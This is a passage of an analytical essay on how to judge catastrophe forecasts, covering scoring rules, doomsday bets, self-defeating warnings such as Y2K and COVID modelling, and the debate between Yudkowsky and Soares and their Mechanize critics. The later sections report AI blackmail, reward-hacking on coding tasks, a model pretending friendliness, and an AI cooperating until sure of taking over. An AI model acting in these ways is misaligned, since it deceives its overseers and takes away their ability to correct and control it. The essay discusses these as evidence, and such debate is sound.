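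Thomas prefers the last row. He thinks people should match their credences to known chances in ordinary situations, and that it would be unfortunate if we needed a theory of what to believe when you have no idea who or where you are before we could reason about coins and volcanoes. This seems right. Someone can still consistently discount survival as evidence, but they have to choose a narrow comparison group and defend it, rather than just say that we wouldn't be here otherwise.

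### Why scoring rewards a forecast of zero

Survival can therefore be good evidence about a risk of extinction, but scoring forecasts of extinction is a bad way to get honest forecasts. A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to report their true credence only if they receive a score whatever happens, and nobody receives a score after an extinction.

Suppose a forecaster's credence in extinction is *q* and they report *p*. With the Brier score, they expect a penalty of *p*² if humanity survives and no penalty otherwise, which averages

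(1 − *q*)*p*²

The expected penalty is smallest when *p* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes, unless they are certain of extinction, in which case every report has an expected penalty of zero. Someone with a credence of 90 per cent expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081 for reporting 90 per cent and no penalty for reporting zero. The logarithmic score has the same defect, because its expected loss, −(1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is also smallest when *p* is zero.

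Lesser catastrophes cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose there is a probability *s* that somebody will be left to do the grading after the catastrophe. The expected penalty is now

(1 − *q*)*p*² + *qs*(1 − *p*)²

and the report that minimises it is

*p* = *qs* / (1 − *q* + *qs*)

This is the anthropic shadow formula with different letters. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 10 chance of leaving someone to grade the forecast, a forecaster who thinks it 50 per cent likely gets the best expected score by reporting 1 in 11. So the 5.5-fold underestimate does arise here, because the scoring creates an incentive to understate the danger, but it isn't a reason to distrust the evidence.

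The same problem affects forecasters' reputations. Comparing forecasts by their likelihood ratio is normally fair to a forecaster who is right, because outcomes in their favour make up for the occasional unlucky one. But nobody would survive to record that a forecast of extinction had come true, so people who warn of extinction can only lose credit for it. An organisation that promoted whoever had the best record on extinction questions would end up promoting people who always put the probability at zero.

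One way round this is to pay forecasters for predicting something we can check now. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) asked forecasters to predict what other forecasters would say. They needed questions with answers to test whether this encourages accuracy, so they randomly assigned some people to this method and others to an ordinary proper scoring rule on outcomes that could be checked. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Tetlock (2022) recommends adding measures like this to the usual ones because feedback about existential risks comes slowly.

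The method removes the incentive to forecast a zero chance of extinction just because nobody would be left to penalize a wrong answer. But it still rewards agreement, so if the other forecasters share a mistake, a forecaster scores best by predicting that mistake. The experiment is encouraging about ordinary questions, but nobody can run the same comparison on extinction.

### Betting on the end of the world

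Bets wouldn't test these forecasts any better, even though people have to risk their own money. A ticket that pays $1 if the world ends is worthless even to someone who is sure it will. A ticket that pays $1 if the world survives should sell for close to $1, ignoring interest, because money has no use in the only case where the ticket doesn't pay. The price of either ticket would imply a risk near zero, whatever the traders believed.

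The economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the danger of AI, avoided this problem in January 2017 by having the optimist pay first. According to *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 straight away, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still running around on the surface of the Earth on that date. The debt passes to heirs, and the two agreed to settle the bet without considering any suspicion that the world is a simulation or that an AI is deceiving everyone.

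If the world ends, Yudkowsky will have had an extra $100 to spend beforehand. Caplan would have been happy to bet at the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings if it ended.

What probability of doom do these terms imply? Two to one suggests 50 per cent, but that leaves out nearly 13 years of interest. If Yudkowsky could borrow at a real interest rate *r* (the rate after inflation), an ordinary $100 loan would cost him 100 × (1 + *r*)^13 dollars to repay. The bet is a better deal than the loan only if his expected repayment is lower, so his break-even credence in doom, *d*, is given by

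(1 − *d*) × 200 = 100 × (1 + *r*)^13

In 2026, when AI had advanced much faster than most people expected, Caplan made a second bet on the same terms with Greg Colburn. He paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the same date (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). The money now doubles in less than four years, so interest matters much less than in the first bet.

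| Real interest rate | Break-even credence, Yudkowsky (13 years) | Break-even credence, Colburn (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

The bottom row shows why Caplan regards the first bet mainly as a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5 per cent. At that rate, he could have doubled his $100 by earning interest on it instead.

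These figures are at most lower limits on what the pessimists believed, since someone with a credence of 90 per cent would also have accepted. A series of offers with different repayment terms could narrow the range. Ignoring interest, a person with a credence *p* in doom should be willing to promise to repay up to 1 / (1 − *p*) times the sum they receive, which is ten times for someone at 90 per cent and 1.11 times for someone at 10 per cent. The same ratio is also the limit on how strongly a good outcome can count against a forecast of *p*.

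Even the lower limit is doubtful in Yudkowsky's case. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and the terms required Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to exploit this winning record. Whether or not Yudkowsky was fully serious, that is a reason to bet unrelated to expected profit. The sum was also small enough for either man to lose without much regret.

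Caplan thinks people who take AI doom seriously should borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and says he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. Their failure to borrow is weaker evidence of insincerity than he suggests. A person who puts the chance of doom at 50 per cent must also expect a 50 per cent chance of having to repay everything, and a few years of luxury may not be worth the risk of ruin. Someone who hopes to prevent the catastrophe has further reasons to avoid bankruptcy.

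If any humans are left on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030, Caplan will win the bet, and people will probably congratulate him on another correct prediction. At a real interest rate of 2 per cent, the bet's break-even credence is 35 per cent, and his win would count against that credence by at most 1 / 0.65, or about 1.5 to 1. It would be much stronger evidence against a credence of 90 per cent, but the bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky's credence was that high. The win would also do little for Caplan's reputation as a forecaster, because nobody will ever see him lose a bet of this kind. He could also win after an AI disaster that had killed a billion people.

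## Warnings that help to prevent what they predict

The record of extinction warnings is misleading because nobody would survive to record a correct one. The record of warnings about lesser disasters can also be misleading, because people act on them. Suppose an engineer tells villagers that their dam has a 90 per cent chance of bursting this winter. They drain the reservoir, and the dam holds. Her record now looks like that of an engineer who badly misjudged the danger. People call a forecast self-defeating if making it helps to prevent what it predicts.

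### Two forecasts in one warning

The engineer's 90 per cent could be a conditional forecast, for a winter in which nobody does anything, or an unconditional one, which also takes into account what the villagers are likely to do. Suppose draining the reservoir lowers the chance to 10 per cent, and the engineer thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they will drain it. Her unconditional forecast is then

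0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.07 + 0.27 = 0.34

So she can honestly give both 90 and 34 per cent for the same dam on the same day. She is right to warn people even though she expects the dam to hold.

If the villagers drain the reservoir, nothing tests the 90 per cent, because that figure was about a winter with a full reservoir. Compare her with a sceptic who says 10 per cent whether or not anyone acts, and who agrees with her about how likely the villagers are to act. When the dam holds, the strength of the evidence depends on what the grader knows:

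| What the grader knows | Engineer's probability of a good outcome | Sceptic's probability | Ratio in favour of the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody acted | 10% | 90% | 9 |
| The villagers drained the reservoir | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Nothing about what the villagers did | 66% | 90% | 1.4 |

By the engineer's figures, the reservoir would have been drained in about 95 per cent of good outcomes (0.63 out of 0.66). A critic who counts good outcomes without checking whether the reservoir was drained will mostly count winters that couldn't have tested her 90 per cent forecast.

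An engineer who said 90 per cent without conditions and then added the "if" in spring deserves less sympathy. Her forecast of what would actually happen should have been 34 per cent. A good outcome had a probability of 0.66 under that forecast and 0.1 under hers, so it favours 34 over 90 by 6.6 to 1.

### When announcing a number changes it

Unconditional forecasts have an odd difficulty, because the villagers' decision may depend on the number they hear. Suppose the chance that they drain the reservoir is equal to the probability that the engineer announces. If she announces *p*, the real chance of the dam bursting is

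0.1*p* + 0.9(1 − *p*) = 0.9 − 0.8*p*

If the engineer announces a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, the actual chance falls to 18 per cent. The only accurate announcement is 50 per cent, since 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. But if she announces 50 per cent to protect her record, the villagers face a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 18 per cent.

If the villagers act only when they hear 50 per cent or more, no single figure the engineer announces will be accurate. Announcing 50 or more lowers the risk to 10 per cent, and announcing less leaves it at 90. The engineer can avoid the problem by publishing two conditional forecasts, 90 per cent if the reservoir is full and 10 per cent if it is empty. Both can be right whatever the villagers decide, and a grader can score the one that applies.

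### The excuse that fits every failure

Anyone whose forecast of disaster fails can say that the warning worked. A columnist quoted in Investment Executive's *The Y2K bug* complained about this after the year 2000 computer problem caused little trouble. The columnist wrote that the doomsayers would have said "I told you so" if the world had melted down, and that they could take the credit since it didn't.

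The excuse has the same defect as "I never ruled it out", because it is available after any good outcome. Unlike that defence, though, it makes a factual claim, which is sometimes true. The good outcome can't show whether it is true, so the forecaster needs other evidence:

- a condition, such as "if nobody acts", that the forecaster stated before the date;
- a known mechanism by which the disaster would have come and the precaution would have stopped it;
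- comparison cases, where people faced the same danger and did little;
- a model that has given correct answers about data that nobody used to build it.

People must also have done enough, early enough, to make a difference. Whether they acted because of the warning affects only how much credit the forecaster deserves. If the villagers emptied the reservoir to mend a pipe, the 90 per cent forecast is as untested as it would be if they had emptied it because of the warning.

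### Imperial College and the uncontrolled epidemic

On 16 March 2020, Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*. They predicted about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States from an unmitigated epidemic, which they explicitly defined as one in the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour".

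They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others, and calculated from this that 81 per cent of the population would catch the virus. They also assumed that 0.9 per cent of those infected would die. In a country of about 65 million people, that comes to nearly half a million deaths, close to the result of their full simulation.

The researchers made separate forecasts for other conditions. If people with symptoms isolated, their households quarantined and the over-70s kept their distance, deaths would fall by about half, but peak demand for intensive care would still be eight times what hospitals could supply. They therefore recommended stronger measures, which would have to continue until there was a vaccine.

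The NZ Herald reported that the British government quickly used the forecasts to design stricter controls, and that the forecasts were also influencing American planning. So the assumption of no restrictions failed within days, partly because of the forecast. On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that, with the restrictions in place, British deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000. He was not retracting the forecast of 510,000 deaths, which assumed no restrictions. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) examined a claim that misread his evidence as a retraction.

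The condition for the 20,000 forecast was largely met, and Britain passed that number of deaths before the end of April. "Unlikely" isn't a numerical probability, but the result still counts against the forecast. Critics who want to judge Ferguson by outcomes should therefore use the 20,000 figure rather than the 510,000 figure.

A country without a lockdown wouldn't be a clean test of the larger figure either. Ferguson and colleagues based the forecast on the assumption that people wouldn't change their behaviour without a government order, although they thought it highly likely that people would.

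But we can still test the forecast's inputs. Plausible estimates of the share of infected people who die ranged from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent. If the same number of people caught the virus, those rates would imply roughly 230,000 and 790,000 deaths in Great Britain. Better measurements of the death rate could therefore support or undermine the forecast of 510,000 deaths without an uncontrolled epidemic. The model's agreement with the deaths recorded up to 14 March does not test its inputs in this way, because the researchers had adjusted the model to reproduce those deaths.

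The risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb (2020) thinks both the pandemic forecasters and their critics were wrong. Pandemics are "fat-tailed", which means a rare, enormous one can outweigh all the rest, so averages of past outbreaks are of very little use for prediction. In his view, nobody should forecast a single death toll, and nobody can judge a forecaster by one result. This is a strong objection to predicting the size of a future pandemic. It is weaker against the forecast of 510,000 deaths, because by March 2020 researchers had rough measurements of how this virus spread and how often it killed, and the country's population limited how many people it could infect.

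### The world without the Montreal Protocol

The mechanism is much better established for the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying it. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman and colleagues, 2009) reports that laboratory measurements, atmospheric observations and models have since firmly established the connection. The Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed in 1987, and its later amendments largely ended CFC production.

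Newman and colleagues modelled a world in which production had instead kept growing by 3 per cent a year. An ozone "hole" is an area where the concentration is below 220 Dobson units, the standard measure. In NASA's account of the results, the hole covers the whole globe by 2040. Average ozone eventually falls below 100 units, whereas under the treaty it recovers to more than 300 by 2064. The ultraviolet index at noon in summer reaches 30 at middle latitudes, where 10 now counts as extreme.

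Nobody will observe the world without the Montreal Protocol, but the excuse that a warning prevented the disaster is much stronger here than usual. Part of the disaster had already happened, since chlorine from CFCs had caused a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Scientists can also use the same chemistry to predict what should happen under the treaty. If CFCs had been harmless, cutting them shouldn't have helped. Newman and colleagues separate the question of whether ozone is changing as expected under the treaty from the question of what would have happened without it, and people can check the first by measurement. Levels of the chemicals are falling, and Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, credit the treaty with putting the ozone layer on the way to recovery.

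This supports the claim that growing use of CFCs would have done severe damage more strongly than it supports the exact figures. The model had to simulate chlorine levels far above any ever observed, and it produced a surprising collapse of ozone over the tropics in the 2050s. Richard Stolarski, one of the researchers, said in Universe Today's *Ozone Success Story* that the result went a little beyond what he had expected and that the quantities might not be absolutely correct.

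The condition also becomes harder to believe in the model's later years. It requires manufacturers to keep increasing production for decades while people in ordinary cities get sunburned in about ten minutes. If the 1987 negotiations had failed, governments would probably have tried again well before 2065. The model is therefore a good guide to what would have happened if nobody had ever acted, but a poor forecast of what would have happened without that particular treaty.

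### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could treat 2000 as 1900. Estimates of the worldwide cost of preparing for 2000 ran as high as $500 billion. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated national efforts under United Nations auspices, said afterwards that the bug would have seriously disrupted vital services if nobody had dealt with it, but that the full extent of the threat "will never be known". That is too pessimistic, because some places did much less about the bug than others, and their outcomes can be compared.

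People had named those places in advance. In September 1999, a US Senate committee was particularly worried about breakdowns in China, Russia, Italy and several oil-producing countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*. In *The Y2K scare*, the economist John Quiggin (2004) reports that Italy's official Y2K body didn't meet until February 1999, and that the country repaired only critical systems. Quiggin was one of the few commentators who had doubted the danger beforehand, and in a later post, *Y2K*, he recalls that the sceptics expected a non-event even for schools, businesses and countries that had done little or nothing.

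New Year's Day 2000 was quiet almost everywhere. That month, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows (2000) wrote that the self-congratulatory explanation that money and cleverness had averted disaster "lost all credibility" as midnight passed safely through Asia and Russia. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), still judged the roughly $100 billion spent in the United States justified, but admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising".

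Defenders of the effort reply, among other things, that late starters did more than their spending suggests. The Cooperation Center compared spending in 50 countries, adjusted for their number of automated systems, and its index ran from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. But repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996 and only a few cents later, because automatic tools had improved. If the price fell from $1 to 3 cents, a late starter could do the same work for about a thirtieth of the money.

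Another reply is that many countries depended less on computers. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but finds it absurd for Italy. He adds that if old programs were the problem, the countries that relied most on old machines should have suffered most.

People may also have hidden their failures. The Senate committee found that 32 countries had reported no incidents to the official website, although reliable news services had reported many there. This is a good reason to distrust the count of small glitches, but a country could hardly hide a failure of its electricity supply or its banks.

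These replies weaken the comparison, as an example shows. Suppose the warning put the chance of serious disruption at 90 per cent for an unprepared country and 10 per cent for a prepared one, while a sceptic put it at 10 per cent for both. If Italy was unprepared, its quiet New Year favours the sceptic by 9 to 1. If there is an even chance that late repairs had prepared Italy, the warning implied a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5 for a good outcome, and the ratio falls to 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. Other unprepared countries add to the evidence, but the ratios don't simply multiply, because the same cheap tools may have prevented disruption in all of them.

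Some of the evidence doesn't depend on what Italy did. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, would fail. By the end of 1999, testing had lowered the projection to 0.001 per cent, at least 2,000 times smaller. Repairs can't explain much of that difference if Quiggin is right that fixing the chips would have meant scrapping much of the equipment they were in.

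Quiggin also points out that 1999 was quiet. Gartner, a consultancy that had promoted concern about the bug, expected 35 per cent of failures to occur that year, since many accounting systems were already dealing with 2000. If ten independent critical failures had been due, the chance of none falling in 1999 would have been 0.65^10, or just over 1 per cent. But if only two had been due, the chance would have been 42 per cent, so Quiggin goes too far when he concludes that the best estimate for 2000 was zero.

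Keith Rankin claimed in his opinion column, *Rankin On Thursday*, that The Gambia did have major problems on the night and that one example is enough to prove the bug was real. Even if he was right about The Gambia, that would show only that the bug existed. It would be little evidence of how often serious failures would have occurred elsewhere.

The evidence counts heavily against forecasts that only an enormous effort could prevent general collapse. It is less clear that the United States could have safely done as little as Italy. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited and fixed faults as they appeared. He asks why Australia, which spent an estimated A$12 billion, didn't copy the countries that borrowed other people's solutions. That would have been a good deal for Australia, but not every country could have done it, because somebody had to pay for the early testing and the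 tools. No country's experience shows what would have happened if all of them had waited.

### Was Attlee wrong about the bomb?

Most of the world ignored Clement Attlee's warning about the atomic bomb. On 28 August 1945, three weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the new British prime minister wrote in a memorandum for a small group of colleagues that he believed "only a bold course can save civilisation", according to The National Archives' *‘Only a bold course can save civilisation’*. The former defence official Michael Quinlan, in his *Introduction* to a collection of cabinet papers, quotes Attlee as saying that even the modern conception of war was "completely out of date" and that governments had to banish war from their calculations.

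Civilisation has survived so far, although the United States and the Soviet Union built large nuclear arsenals. The British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate* recounts that Attlee's own government also decided to make a British bomb, without American help.

Readers of the memorandum have since disagreed about whether Attlee was wrong. Some think he plainly was, because the great powers kept their military bases and ambitions, prepared for nuclear war in order to deter it, and avoided it. The near misses suggest that deterrence could easily have failed, but on this reading Attlee had predicted near-certain disaster, not just a considerable risk. Others reply that deterrence didn't work, even though it didn't end in disaster. Soviet records that became available after the Cold War showed that Western strategists had seriously misunderstood the people they were trying to deter. Attlee's critics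 answer that the strategists' mistakes wouldn't make his prediction right.

The critics have a point, because Attlee can't say that his warning worked. Governments mostly failed to do what he asked, so the condition of his forecast was roughly met. Counting the United Nations or later arms treaties as the bold course would make almost any diplomacy qualify. How much the good outcome counts against him depends on details he didn't give. Survival counts against him by up to 100 to 1 if he meant that there was a 99 per cent chance of ruin within 80 years, but hardly at all if he meant that ruin would come sooner or later. As with Russell's forecast five years later, survival does count against the idea that only a transformation of world politics could get humanity through the following decades.

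Whether deterrence worked is a separate question. A policy works if it makes disaster less likely, but disaster can be avoided even when the policy does nothing. Suppose the chance of nuclear war without deterrence would have been 50 per cent. The chance of peace was then 90 per cent if deterrence cut the chance of war to 10 per cent, 50 per cent if it made no difference, and 30 per cent if it raised the chance of war to 70 per cent. Peace is therefore evidence that deterrence helped, but it favours that conclusion over no effect by only 1.8 to 1, and over harm by 3 to 1.

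Records of what leaders were thinking would be better evidence. They could show whether leaders held back in a crisis because they feared retaliation, which would mean deterrence worked on that occasion, or because a message happened to arrive in time, which would be luck. Attlee's alternative has no comparison cases, since no group of nuclear powers has tried to give up war altogether. Some of his critics mention the Munich agreement of 1938, when Britain and France tried to keep the peace by letting Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia but were at war with him within a year. The comparison is weak because neither side in 1938 could have destroyed the other within hours.

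## Testing the reasoning before the deadline

The villagers below the dam can learn something about the engineer's forecast before spring. If she gives the dam a 90 per cent chance of bursting because she thinks the foundations are dissolving, there should be signs of this in the autumn, when there is still time to drain the reservoir. Suppose one sign is cloudy water seeping out below the dam. She puts the probability of cloudy seepage by the end of November at 80 per cent. Her critic, who thinks the foundations are sound and gives the dam a 10 per cent chance of bursting, puts it at 20 per cent, because storms sometimes stir up mud.

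An intermediate event is informative only if the rival views gave it different probabilities. This is the law of likelihood again, applied early. A villager who starts out undecided between the two views should respond like this:

| What happens by the end of November | Engineer's probability | Critic's probability | Credence in the engineer's view afterwards | Estimated chance of a burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
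| Cloudy seepage | 80% | 20% | 80% | 74% |
| Clear seepage | 20% | 80% | 20% | 26% |
| Heavy rain | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

The last column is based on the assumption that the event matters only as evidence of which view is right. The engineer predicted the rain, but her critic predicted it just as confidently, so the rain is not evidence for her view over the critic's.

A few early tests can outweigh the final outcome. If three signs like the cloudy water appear, and each favours the engineer by 4 to 1, together they favour her by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If the dam then holds, that favours her critic by 9 to 1, but the combined evidence still favours her by about 7 to 1. This works only if the signs are independent and both sides give their probabilities in advance.

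### The charge against Yudkowsky and Soares

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if companies build superintelligent AI with methods like today's, it will have preferences very unlike ours and will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In November 2025, three co-founders of the company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, replied in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that a theory about how training shapes AI systems should make testable predictions about systems that already exist, and they call it "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for an example of an unfriendly superintelligence.

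They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models, or how easy it would be to make them behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had been compatible with both all along.

As evidence, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI behaviour in an online appendix to their book, including Claude Opus 4's blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". They say a theory of "alien drives" predicts this behaviour, while the theory that it's easy to make AIs nice does not. Barnett and colleagues answer that the behaviour is rare and that all of it is recognisably human, since Hitler was human too.

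Both sides could be right about the list, because they are comparing the alien-drives theory with different alternatives. Suppose, using invented figures, that the probability of a chatbot turning viciously antisemitic at some point was 5 per cent if AIs are easy to make nice, 20 per cent if they have alien drives, and 40 per cent if they have human ones. The incident would then favour alien drives over niceness by 4 to 1, and human drives over alien ones by 2 to 1.

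Barnett and colleagues call the alien-drives theory unfalsifiable, but they also say the incidents point to the opposite conclusion. If so, the incidents must be less probable under the theory than under a rival, which makes the theory falsifiable. Their better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares never made clear predictions in advance.

Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the friendly behaviour that millions of users see every day, because companies train a model repeatedly until it says friendly things. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could say the same of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office, since a poisoner would bring cookies too. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because long experience of colleagues gives the poisoning theory a tiny prior probability, and nobody has comparable experience of superintelligent AI. If a sincere model would act friendly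 99 per cent of the time and a pretender 95 per cent, a friendly conversation favours sincerity by only 1.04 to 1. A million such conversations wouldn't multiply into overwhelming evidence either, because a pretender would have the same reason to act friendly in all of them.

But someone who discounts good behaviour must still take some reassurance from the absence of bad behaviour if its presence would make them more worried. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of catastrophe at 80 per cent. They think it equally likely that researchers will or won't catch a model plotting against its makers next year, and would go up to 90 per cent if they did. The two possible later estimates have to average 80, as with the election forecasts, so the pessimist has to go down to 70 per cent if researchers don't catch one. Anyone who has grown more worried because of recent incidents has therefore admitted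 that their view was testable, and that a quieter few years should have reassured them.

Other defenders say the demand for evidence is misplaced. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued that the case has to rest on logic, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. The commenter added that when researchers do produce it in weaker models, people dismiss the result as artificial. This is a fair defence of taking the danger seriously, but a logical argument is only as certain as its premises. Some of these premises are about what training does to a model's goals, which researchers can study now.

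### Whether untestability cuts both ways

People arguing online about these forecasts have repeatedly given a different reply, that falsifiability is a relation between two views. If the pessimist and the optimist give the same probabilities to everything that happens before the end, nobody can test either view against the other before then, so it would be unfair to hold this against only one of them.

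People who make this reply often compare the pessimist to someone who warns that a fire in a room will grow until it kills the dog. The fire's growth is evidence against the view that it would go out, but not against the view that it would grow and the dog would survive. Likewise, they say, pessimists predicted powerful, general AI when most people thought it was a fantasy, and many of those people have since accepted that prediction while still rejecting the prediction of catastrophe.

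Critics object that the relation isn't symmetric. If Jesus returned tomorrow, that would contradict the claim that he never will, but no number of days without him could contradict the claim that he will. The usual answer is that anyone who expects him to return must give some probability to his returning tomorrow, so each day without him counts a little against their view.

The two sides mean different things by the word. Strict falsification is asymmetric, as the religious example shows. Likelihood ratios are symmetric in one respect, because an observation that gives a ratio of 1 for the pessimist against the optimist also gives 1 for the optimist against the pessimist. So the reply defeats the argument that the doom forecast must be false because nobody can test it early, but it doesn't support the forecast. When the evidence can't separate two views, people are left with their priors,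 and someone who puts doom above 99 per cent needs a very good reason for that prior.

Many critics suspect that a good reason to forecast catastrophe would also have produced earlier predictions that could be checked. An astronomer who is sure that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also say where it will appear in the sky next month. Defenders reply that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. Anyone can predict that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, will beat a human player, even without being able to predict its moves. Similarly, nobody knows when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour, because the probability that it lasts longer is 1 in 2^60, or about one in a billion billion.

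These examples show that some endpoints are easy to predict, but both predictions rest on plenty of earlier evidence, from Stockfish's other games and from other atoms of the same kind. The forecast about AI has no such record. Climate scientists can't predict the weather on a particular day in 2040, but they forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070 as well as that of 2100. It seems reasonable to ask a confident pessimist for intermediate predictions too, as long as critics don't insist on choosing them, since a theory about the goals that training produces needn't predict the year an AI will pass a law exam.

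### A largely automated economy with people still alive

Barnett's own proposed test is based on the economy, and a question on the prediction market Manifold, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, sets out its terms. The test begins when, on a credible estimate, advanced AI systems receive a larger share of the world's output than human workers do. If some people are still alive 24 months later, traders' bets depend on whether Yudkowsky publicly and unambiguously admits that he was wrong. If everyone has died, the question is void. In one snapshot, the market put the probability of an admission at 46 per cent, which measures how traders expect Yudkowsky to behave, not how dangerous they think AI is.

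Whether he *should* admit it depends on which forecast he made. The table uses invented probabilities to compare three versions of the forecast with the view of a sceptic who puts the chance of survival at 99 per cent.

| Version of the forecast | Probability that people are alive 24 months later | Ratio in favour of the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can run the economy kills everyone almost at once | 5% | about 20 |
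| AI kills everyone once it can, which may be before or after automation | 50% | about 2 |
| AI cooperates until it is certain to win, which takes much longer | 95% | 1.04 |

Survival would be strong evidence against the first version and almost no evidence against the third. The book seems closest to the second. In a passage that Barnett and colleagues quote, Yudkowsky and Soares set the threshold at the point where an AI is powerful enough to kill everyone, which need not be the point where it earns more than human workers.

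The question's wording has other gaps. It counts any AI system with the general ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as advanced, so a great many modest systems could in principle meet the condition even if none were smarter than a human. The question also describes Yudkowsky as expecting doom unless there are breakthroughs in AI safety. If the breakthroughs came first, survival wouldn't test his forecast. And a disaster that killed nearly everyone would count as survival, as it would in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky.

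The test also comes very late. If the second version of the forecast is right, people may be running the test at about the time they lose the ability to use the result. Barnett and colleagues' objection to the line between harmless and all-powerful AI offers a better source of early tests. Microsoft, they argue, would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can watch for problems and correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a story about captive dragons that will together roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grew up. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows how dragons would behave. It would be more useful to ask both sides how they expect half-grown dragons to behave. If half-grown dragons would behave perfectly whether or not they are dangerous, the owners will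 learn nothing from years of good behaviour, but if dangerous ones would sometimes snap at their keepers, each year without an attack is some evidence that the dragons are safe.

### Whether unprecedented events have definite probabilities

Some critics doubt that there is a definite probability to test. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay from 2026, calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity is canonical, even though nobody has seen it happen, because everyone uses the same mechanics and keeps correcting the estimate with new observations. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, because rival frameworks fit the history of AI so far equally well. The likelihood ratio between them therefore stays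 near 1, and everyone keeps their prior.

In the essay's account, reasonable people can start with different priors because they use different frameworks, which it treats as programming languages. It relies on a common way of setting priors, which favours theories that take a shorter program to state. Each extra bit halves a theory's prior. But a theory that is short in one language can be long in another. Suppose the theory that the future is dangerous takes 5 fewer bits to state than the theory that it is safe in one framework, and 5 more bits in another. The prior odds on the dangerous theory are then 32 to 1 in the first framework and 1 to 32 in the second. If the dangerous theory implies a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe and the safe one implies 10 per cent, the overall chance is about 88 per cent in the first framework and about 12 per cent in the second.

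If people using the two frameworks interpreted new evidence in the same way, it would largely remove the difference between their estimates. Evidence favouring the dangerous theory by 10,000 to 1 would put both estimates near 90 per cent. But the essay also warns that they may interpret evidence in opposite ways. For example, a new model might find many unknown security holes in software. Under one framework, this shows that capabilities are outrunning control and raises the estimated risk, while under the other it is a warning that will push governments to regulate, which lowers the estimated risk. More events of this kind could drive the two estimates further apart.

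The essay is persuasive about how such disagreements persist, but it overstates how immune they are to evidence. It makes an assumption about the rival views, that the ratio stays near 1, which neither side accepts. Yudkowsky and Soares think the incidents on their list favour their view, while Barnett and colleagues think the friendliness of current models favours theirs. The essay's claim that a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't wash out the priors could be true of a forecast with no deadline. But if one person had given a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe within 50 years and another had given 10 per cent, 50 years without a catastrophe would favour the second forecast by 9 to 1.

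Another objection in the essay concerns loosely defined events. People sometimes define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. No finite period of observation can confirm that a loss is permanent, so any rule for deciding by a set date whether the catastrophe has happened will misclassify some futures. This is a problem for that definition, but not for "everyone is dead by 2100".

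The Cosmos Institute essay distinguishes proximate estimates from ultimate ones. Early in the COVID pandemic, hospitalisation rates were proximate estimates, and the share of infected people who would die was the ultimate one. Epidemiologists had models connecting the two, which they could check against actual deaths. Researchers can measure how often an AI system deceives people under laboratory conditions, but nobody has a tested model for estimating the probability of extinction from that measurement. The essay recommends testing narrower claims directly, such as whether an AI system that learns to misbehave at one task will misbehave at others.

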